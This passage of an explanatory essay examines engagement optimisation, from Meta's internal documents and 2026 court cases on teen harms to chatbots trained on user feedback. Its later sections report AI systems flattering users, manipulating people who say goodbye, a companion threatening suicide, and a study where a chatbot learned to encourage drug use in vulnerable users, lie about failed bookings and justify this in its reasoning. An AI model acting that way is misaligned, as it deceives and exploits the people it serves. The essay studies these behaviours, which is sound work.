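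Some of the harm from heavy use can cost the platform money. A 2023 Instagram presentation called problematic use a "driver of churn" and reported that teenagers whose use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. Training a system on long-term value should therefore reward it somewhat for avoiding such use, but the reward may be too small. Suppose 4.2% of these teenagers delete the app each month, compared with 2% of other teenagers. With a monthly discount factor of γ = 0.99, a teenager in the first group is still worth more to the platform if they bring in at least 73% more advertising revenue a month. Someone who spends four hours a day on the app instead of 40 minutes could easily bring in that much more.

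### What the courts decided

Three cases in 2026 ended in different ways, and only two of them produced findings against Meta.

| Case | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles: an individual user against Meta and YouTube | $6 million in damages, March | Jury found negligent design; both companies plan to appeal |
| New Mexico against Meta | $942 million in damages, and an order in August to change protections for teenagers | Court judgment |
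| Oakland: California and other states against Meta | $17 billion settlement, August | No finding and no admission of wrongdoing |

The Los Angeles jury assigned 70% of the liability to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so the jury didn't have to find that either company intended to harm anyone. The plaintiff's case was the first of more than 1,500 brought by individuals, and the verdict doesn't establish how many of the other plaintiffs were harmed.

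In Oakland, four states presented the case against Meta for a group of 29. The eight jurors only advised Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who would decide the outcome herself. In June she had refused Meta's request to reject the states' claims without a trial. She found enough evidence to hold a trial but did not decide whether the states were right.

One dispute was about the word "addictive". Meta argued that its denials couldn't be false because the standard manuals of mental disorders don't list social media addiction. Gonzalez Rogers didn't accept that a formal diagnosis was needed, since people could understand "addictive" to mean that the apps cause compulsive use. She left it to the trial to determine whether they do. In Los Angeles, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use", by which he meant using something more than you feel good about.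 Zuckerberg, under oath, answered "Yes" when a lawyer asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

The trial opened on 18 August and ended eight days later when the two sides settled. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced the agreement, which still needed court approval at the time. Meta's *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026) presented the agreement as building on the company's longstanding efforts to support teenagers.

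The size of the settlement is weak evidence about who was right. The states put Meta's realistic exposure at around $200 billion. If Meta thought it had a 9% chance of losing that much, paying $17 billion would save it money on average. Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta’s $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media*, doubted that Meta would have agreed to settle without the threat of enormous penalties.

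### Safety settings and time spent

The internal documents are most useful where they show employees weighing a particular protection against its effect on growth. In 2019, a Meta researcher recommended making younger users' accounts private by default, so that strangers couldn't see their posts. Staff estimated in 2020 that this would reduce Instagram's daily teenage users by 2.2%, which one of them called "HUGE". On 24 August, another employee wrote that Meta had scrapped the launch because of concerns about growth.

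If the loss had been permanent and revenue had fallen in proportion, it would have reduced a $270 lifetime value by about $6. The estimate doesn't count what a teenager gains from being harder for strangers to find, except to the extent that safer teenagers stay longer. Meta eventually made private accounts the default for everyone under 18 in 2024, as part of its Teen Accounts package.

George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told the Oakland jury that he and his team were forbidden to make safety settings the default for teenagers, for fear that teenagers would spend less time on the app. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that performance reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (2026). Both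 men were giving their own accounts, and the case settled before Meta could present its full defence. Meta's lawyer called the internal messages "loose language" and pointed to the time-management tools the company had offered since 2018.

Changing a default can matter much more than adding an optional tool, as the automatic subscription renewals showed. Meta reports that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the Teen Accounts restrictions on Instagram. These users need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so we can't tell from that figure how many would have chosen them. But it suggests that Meta could have protected most younger teenagers earlier by changing the default.

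Documents in Norring's packet describe similar choices at other companies. TikTok staff considered letting vulnerable users reset their feeds or switch to unpersonalised ones, but worried about advertising revenue. YouTube staff recognised that limiting autoplay at night could help young people sleep. Norring selected these documents to support her case for new laws, so they can't show how often the companies put safety first.

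Meta's reports on harm also depended on what it chose to count. Its "prevalence" figures covered content that broke its rules. Béjar testified that the harm users reported in his own research was 100 to 400 times higher. Part of such a gap can come from counting posts instead of people. If 0.05% of posts break the rules and teenagers each see 100 posts a day, about 30% of the teenagers will see at least one of those posts in a week. Another part comes from distressing posts that break no rule, such as a video that stops just before an injury.

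### Do people want what keeps them using an app?

Independent experiments can test, without relying on leaked messages, whether people use these apps more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and gave some of them a tool for setting daily limits on their own use of social media, web browsers and YouTube. People given the tool cut their use of these apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although nobody paid them to use the tool.

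Another group received money for using the apps less. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they stopped. This suggests that part of everyday use is habit. Allcott and colleagues used all the results to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. People may be happy with the rest. The estimate depends on their economic model, and the participants were adults who had volunteered for a study of phone use.

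If a third of a user's time on an app comes from impulse, a ranking system that learns from behaviour will partly learn to satisfy impulses, as in the model of the party guest and the crisps. In the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues, engagement-ranked tweets made readers angrier than chronological ones. Milli and colleagues also asked roughly 800 users whether they wanted to see each tweet. Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed.

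Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility towards political opponents, but it may also have shown people fewer tweets from the other side. Asking people what they want therefore avoids some of the problems of engagement ranking, but ranking by their answers can still produce a feed that isn't good for public debate. Engagement also has some value as a guide, because for most tweets it agreed reasonably well with what users said they wanted.

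People may also keep using a platform they wish didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American university students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, the average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But students would on average have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

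The two TikTok figures differ by $87, which is how much a student loses by being absent while everyone else is there. A platform can profit from that loss because the prospect of it keeps people from leaving, even if they get little from the app itself. In a document from Norring's packet, Snap staff described Snapchat's disappearing posts as driving "FOMO", the fear of missing out. However, the study measured a four-week break among students, who might value a permanent closure differently.

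### How large is the average harm?

None of these experiments shows that social media has made teenagers in general much unhappier, and there is fairly strong evidence against a large average effect. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the research didn't support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

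In experiments, people who quit social media felt slightly better. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which raised their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a later study that Allcott and colleagues ran with Meta before the 2020 election, six weeks away improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Changes of these sizes would move a person from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and the 54th.

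Meta had started a smaller study of the same kind in 2020, called Project Mercury. Jacobs writes in *Meta shut down an internal study* that people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project, and the school districts suing it say it buried the results. The company says the method was flawed. Staff suspected that negative press had influenced what people reported. This concern is reasonable because participants know they have quit, but it also applies to the published experiments. If Meta was confident in that explanation, it could have published the results with the criticism attached.

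The average effect can be small even when a few people are seriously harmed. In a 2019 survey of 20,000 Facebook users, Meta researchers found that about 3% of those in the United States had problematic use, meaning they felt a lack of control and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships. If Facebook lowered the well-being of those 3% by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average effect would be only 0.03 standard deviations. Deactivation experiments also remove one person while their friends stay, so they can't measure the benefit of everyone leaving together. Most of their participants were adults, whereas the survey found problematic use most often in teenagers and young adults.

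Both sides in Oakland cited the same Meta survey. The states pointed to the one in five teenagers who felt worse after using the apps, and Meta pointed to the 41% who felt positively. The two figures are compatible, but neither measures how much better or worse the teenagers felt, or how they would have felt without the apps.

In a separate Meta survey of 13- to 15-year-olds, 27% reported witnessing bullying on Instagram in a single week, 13% reported receiving unwanted sexual advances and 8.4% reported seeing content about self-harm. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* argues that such experiences are direct harms, so the usual objection that correlation isn't causation doesn't apply to them. This is right for a threatening message, which harms the recipient whether or not average well-being falls. But the survey doesn't measure how much of the bullying would have happened elsewhere, or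 how much the ranking system added.

### What the algorithm did and what managers did

Optimisation can cause harm that nobody asked for. In 2019, Meta staff examined the accounts that Instagram suggested people follow. Minors made up 7% of the suggestions it gave to adults in general, but 27% of those it gave to adults whose behaviour looked like grooming. A staff note on one such case, also in Norring's packet, said the recommendation algorithms "worked as intended". A system trained to suggest accounts people will follow had probably learned whom these adults tended to follow, as it would for someone who follows chefs.

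Once staff had found the pattern, the response was up to management. Norring cites a 2024 document as showing that Meta didn't begin to address the problem in its recommendation systems until the second half of 2023. The company did restrict messages from unknown adults to some teenagers in 2021. The decision on private accounts also involved people more than algorithms, since employees had the recommendation and an estimate of its cost.

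A 2023 chat among Meta staff is less clear. One employee wrote, "We literally are optimizing teen feeds for engagement", and complained that none of the company's planned projects addressed this. Another joked that regulators had asked Meta to stop, and it had built 30 tools instead. An unpublished Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents had found that parental controls did little to reduce compulsive use. Someone in the chat claimed that Meta could make the change regulators wanted at "very little topline cost", meaning little lost revenue. If that was true, profit doesn't fully explain why managers kept the objective. But the claim was only an opinion, and the lost revenue might have been large.

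The Oakland trial was unlikely to settle how much harm the ranking itself causes. Gonzalez Rogers limited the states' claims about harmful design because of Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The remaining design claims covered only filters that alter people's appearance, tools for limiting time and the option of having several Instagram accounts.

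In a separate case about California's limits on personalised feeds for teenagers, Meta (2025) argued that the US Constitution protects its feeds as speech because they reflect its own "expressive choices". That argument makes it harder for Meta to claim that nobody chose the effects of its ranking, although managers can choose what a system should maximise without knowing which posts it will show to a particular 13-year-old.

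## What happens when chatbots are trained or designed to keep their users?

Because a chatbot writes its own replies instead of choosing among other people's posts, as a feed does, a company that trains one to please or keep its users can change anything it tells them. The training often uses a reward model, which learns from past feedback to predict how people would rate a reply. That feedback traditionally came from paid annotators who followed the company's guidelines. Companies can get feedback from users for free and learn more from it about what their customers like, but some customers like answers that are bad for them.

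### How Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of Meta employees trained versions of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, to get more heart reactions. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand.

The team wanted feedback that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They tested the link to satisfaction by checking which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A first-day rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. If 40% of new users would normally return, 8% higher odds means about 42%. Thumbs-up ratings had a weaker link with retention, and thumbs-down ratings were associated with lower retention.

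As with Pinterest's "Successful Sessions", the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would make anyone return. Even if more hearts did bring people back, raising the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, the largest increase Meta achieved, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. This estimate assumes that the heart rate in the analysis is the share of replies that get a heart.

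Next, the team trained a reward model on a million past replies, 10% of which had received a heart. The model predicted the probability that the latest reply in a conversation would get a heart, based on up to ten turns. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual heart rate. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores.

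Finally, the team used the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring one. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgements. The three versions of the chatbot differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
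|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta measured the changes in hearts by randomly assigning users to one of the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Hearts per million replies rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. Safety scores fell by similar amounts with both. The paper says the training raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That description is generous given the 16% fall in safety scores, but a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so it is hard to tell how much worse the answers became.

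The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart to a warm message at the end of a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The aggressive version began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

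Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back, but optimizing for them produced a chatbot that tried to end the conversation. This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the result went against the firm's interests. Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving hearts less weight. They suggest trying other signals, including retention itself, but warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies.

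Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. A cheerful wrong answer about a tax form may soon cause trouble, but someone who asks whether to leave a partner may never find out whether the advice was good.

### Chai and the length of conversations

Chai Research had already used a more direct measure of engagement. Its app lets people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional people. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on signs of user interest taken from the app's conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. They also tried requests for a replacement reply and users' star ratings as signs of interest.

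Chai had its chatbot draft several replies and showed the user the one that a reward model predicted would be most engaging. Chai trained the reward model but didn't retrain the chatbot, and conversations got longer when the reward model had more training data. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

Chai's evidence about retention is stronger than Meta's because Chai compared groups with and without the reward model and counted who came back over the next 30 days. If those who returned brought in as much money per person as before, revenue from a group of new users after their first month would also be about 30% higher.

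Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer and return because they enjoy the conversation. That may be true of most Chai users, who come to the app to be entertained. But a user also sends another message when a reply worries them, starts an argument or asks them not to leave. The simplest version of the training data would count all those replies as successes.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

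User feedback can also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or bad for them. The best-known case is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT had started praising almost anything they said, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The company believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

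Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update. It later said it should have paid more attention to the expert testers.

OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so we don't know how much of the flattery that reward caused. The explanation is plausible because people rate ChatGPT's replies within seconds, long before they find out whether, for example, a business plan it praised works. Praise for a bad plan is like the glossy products in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, which look good until after the customer has paid.

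Many people notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from the second half of 2025. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing deliberately weak ideas. Others asked the same question in different ways, compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or presented their own work as someone else's. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up called it a "yes man" after it supported every bad suggestion.

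Not all users wanted ChatGPT to stop being sycophantic. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often looked for affirming replies and valued them. Other users thought such people were the most likely to become dependent. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. That figure doesn't measure how common addiction is among ChatGPT users, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy.

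### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users, because companies can't ethically train a chatbot to harm real people as an experiment. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already had safety training. Another language model simulated the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

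They chose four situations in which pleasing the user might conflict with helping them.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Approval | To encourage the habit |
| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
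| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the first situation more realistic by having most users give good ratings only to sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habits, it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also worked with other cues.

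Such targeting is hard to find by testing a chatbot on average users. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and it gives harmful advice to 90% of them and to nobody else. A tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 40% chance of seeing no harmful advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the chatbot trained with a user population that was 2% vulnerable.

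The 2% was an assumption, and nobody knows the true share. But at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so even 2% would be 14 million people.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of it. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a company could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

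The researchers also asked trained chatbots to write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a company can't rely on it to reveal manipulation. It also doesn't establish what caused the advice, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

### How far do the simulations apply to real chatbots?

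The simulated users are the weakest part of the experiment. Williams and colleagues decided what these users would reward, and they describe the setup for the third situation as unrealistic. The results therefore show what a chatbot can learn if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. The researchers argue that the number matters less because the chatbot can learn to target the users who reward harm, even if they are a small minority.

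The model was also small, even for 2024. Harmful behaviour increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters too, but leading commercial models have much more extensive safety training. They may also be better at working out which users are vulnerable, so we can't tell from small models whether the problem would be milder or worse in large ones.

Most of the training optimized only one or two replies ahead. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, though the training was unstable. In earlier simulations by Carroll and others, recommenders with a long horizon shifted users' tastes much further than those with a short one. A chatbot that answers one question at a time can do harm without a long-term plan, because users approve of a reply before its consequences appear.

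A separate experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), which Williams and colleagues cite in support, used real people as judges. Training a language model on the judges' approval made it better at misleading them about its answers to factual and coding questions. Misleading people about such answers is much less serious than encouraging drug use, but the model did it without any information about the judges as individuals that it could use.

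El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a milder effect when they trained chatbots to win customers. They had 20 simulated customers with different personalities judge two sales pitches for the same product, then trained the chatbot to write more like the winning pitch. They based the pitches on real Amazon product descriptions and told the chatbots to stay truthful. They ran similar contests for election messages and social media posts.

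"Moloch's Bargain" reports in its abstract a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, but each comes from a different training method.

| Model and training | Gain in share of contests won | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on winning pitches | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, also trained to predict customers' thoughts | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
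| Qwen, trained on winning pitches | 0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, also trained to predict customers' thoughts | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 14% rise amounts to about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. The other model, Qwen3 8B, became proportionally much more deceptive but hardly sold any more. In the social media contests, false claims in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%, while those in Llama's became less common. Overall, undesirable content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, though the size of the change varied a lot.

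El and Zou also asked people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy a product. People chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated customers. But each comparison ended with a single choice, and nobody could return a disappointing product or avoid the seller next time. Training a system on lifetime value would penalize it for returns and lost repeat sales if customers discovered the deception.

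### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that companies sell as friends or partners. Unlike users of other apps, their users often say goodbye before leaving, which shows the company exactly when it is about to lose their attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. People who had sent more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and in the longest conversations more than half did.

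De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
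| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4%, excluding Flourish, a wellness app whose company has a legally recognised public purpose. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or said it needed them. In others, it hinted at something interesting to come, ignored the goodbye, or described itself physically holding the user back.

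We can't tell from these rates why the apps behave this way. Such replies may come from training on engagement, from instructions written by the company, or from romantic fiction in the training data. Chai has published its method for lengthening conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that De Freitas and colleagues treated as commercial. Flourish shows that an app can avoid these replies completely, so a company that keeps them is choosing to, even if nobody there wrote them.

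To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or keep talking. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
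|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five replies kept people talking for longer, but enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while the other replies made some people angry enough to answer back. The study also examined 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and an engagement measure would count those messages as a success.

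Begging and grabbing made people want to quit the app, so a company that cares about lifetime value has a reason to remove those tactics. The hint kept people longest and didn't significantly change their intention to quit. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but apparently not by enough to put them off. A system trained over a long horizon might therefore stop begging and grabbing but keep using the hint.

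The experiments were artificial in some ways. The researchers paid participants and told them when to say goodbye, and the figures for quitting reflect what people said they would do with a fictional app. A second trial with 1,160 people confirmed that the hint works, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The experiments don't show that an extra minute and a half of talking makes someone a more profitable customer. But De Freitas and colleagues note that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases can benefit from longer use and higher lifetime value.

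### Trying to leave a companion

Ending a relationship with a chatbot is harder than leaving it for the evening. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion, nearly all aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Some participants used companion apps, while others had formed relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

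One woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. Another decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion said it had missed her.

In another case, a user of an app called BIMOBIMO said that her companion would get angry during arguments and block her, so she had to win it back. The app allowed a limited number of free messages a day. Arguments used them up quickly, and she then had to pay to continue making up.

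A person may also give a mixed account of their own welfare. One 20-year-old said his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. He also said he had wanted to leave Kindroid, one of the apps he used, but kept going back because its characters seemed so lifelike.

Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is, especially since Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from imitating fiction rather than from the company's training. But the company still offered the character to the public and profited if people kept using it.

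### Do companions make people less lonely?

AI companions can reduce loneliness, at least for a while. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research as evidence, including a study in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The participants had agreed to a fixed amount of use, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company encourages people to talk for as long as possible.

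*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to make people less emotionally dependent than freely chosen topics did.

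People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people. The researchers didn't randomise how much people used it, so this is only a correlation. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, heavy use may make people lonelier, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly limit or encourage use, as Allcott and colleagues did for social media.

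Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomised experiment by Jiang and colleagues that comes closer to measuring what companions replace. It found that, for some groups, investing in a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. A companion could therefore reduce someone's loneliness this week and still leave them with fewer friends next year. Their dependence on the companion would then make them a more valuable customer, just as a recommender can gain by changing what its users want.

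### What chatbot makers say they optimise

OpenAI says it isn't trying to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it cares more about whether people get what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It said it also looks at whether people return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to test ads in the United States for users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that they wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and repeated that it doesn't optimise for time spent.

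Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took a different position the following month in *Claude is a space to think* (2026). It said it would keep Claude free of advertising and rely on business contracts and paid subscriptions. It argued that even advertisements kept separate from a chatbot's answers create an incentive to maximise how long people stay and how often they return. The argument is reasonable, but it also helps Anthropic sell its product against a competitor's.

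Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use what people say to Meta AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on its other apps. Longer conversations could then increase Meta's advertising revenue even if the chatbot never showed an advertisement.

A company's revenue model affects how much it gains from extra use. Suppose each reply costs a company one cent. A subscriber who pays $20 a month yields a monthly margin of $17 if they send 300 messages, but only $8 if they send 1,200. A free user whose advertisements earn two cents per message yields $3 at 300 messages and $12 at 1,200. With a monthly retention rate of 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.99, their lifetime values are as follows.

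| | 300 messages a month | 1,200 messages a month |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | $286 | $134 |
| Free user who sees advertisements | $50 | $202 |

The company loses money when the subscriber talks more, unless the extra use raises the subscriber's retention rate above 98%. It gains from every extra message the free user sends. A company with both kinds of customer therefore has opposite incentives about how much each talks, but wants both to come back next month.

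A company could keep a promise not to optimise for time spent and still train its chatbot to raise retention, either by making it more useful or by making people depend on it. A person might use ChatGPT every day because it does their job well, or because they no longer feel able to make a decision without asking it.

A company's stated objective doesn't determine what its chatbot learns. ChatGPT learned to flatter people, though OpenAI never said it wanted that. A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and releases the one people return to most may accidentally select for long-term influence over users, as in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues.

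## What could make the objective serve the customer?

A company needs a better measure of what customers get from its chatbot to tell whether they return because it is useful or because they depend on it. The company could also stop rewarding its systems for certain kinds of influence, or give the key decisions to staff whose pay doesn't depend on retention. If it does none of these, a court or legislature may impose limits.

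### Asking customers

Many platforms already ask people what they think of individual posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on published and leaked documents and a workshop with 18 participants from industry and research. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys, with questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time.

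Few people see a survey, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It then adds the prediction to its ranking formula, alongside predicted likes and comments. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is weak but still useful. If a platform picks the post with the best predicted answer out of 100, that post's actual survey score will on average be about 0.5 standard deviations above the typical post's, compared with 2.5 if the predictions were perfect.

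When Facebook ranked political posts by users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question in a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, though predictions from other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on the link to retention.

The evidence is better for quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who views it. Facebook removed some of these scores, including one that demoted clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months. A short test would have favoured the worse product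 in both cases, as with Google's advertisements.

Goodhart's law applies to surveys too. Suppose viewers give high ratings both to videos that teach them something and to videos that flatter them. Once the platform ranks videos by these ratings, flattery becomes an easy way to reach more people, and the platform's own model will learn to favour it. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings may have affected ChatGPT in the same way.

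The company can also choose a question that gets the answer it wants. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get different responses. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Facebook wanted to justify showing people less misinformation, but another company could choose a question that makes a profitable feed look good.

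A service's average satisfaction score can rise because dissatisfied users leave. If 600 of its 1,000 users are satisfied, the score is 60%. If half of the other 400 quit, it rises to 75%, although the service hasn't improved for anyone. Counting satisfied users instead of taking the average would avoid this problem.

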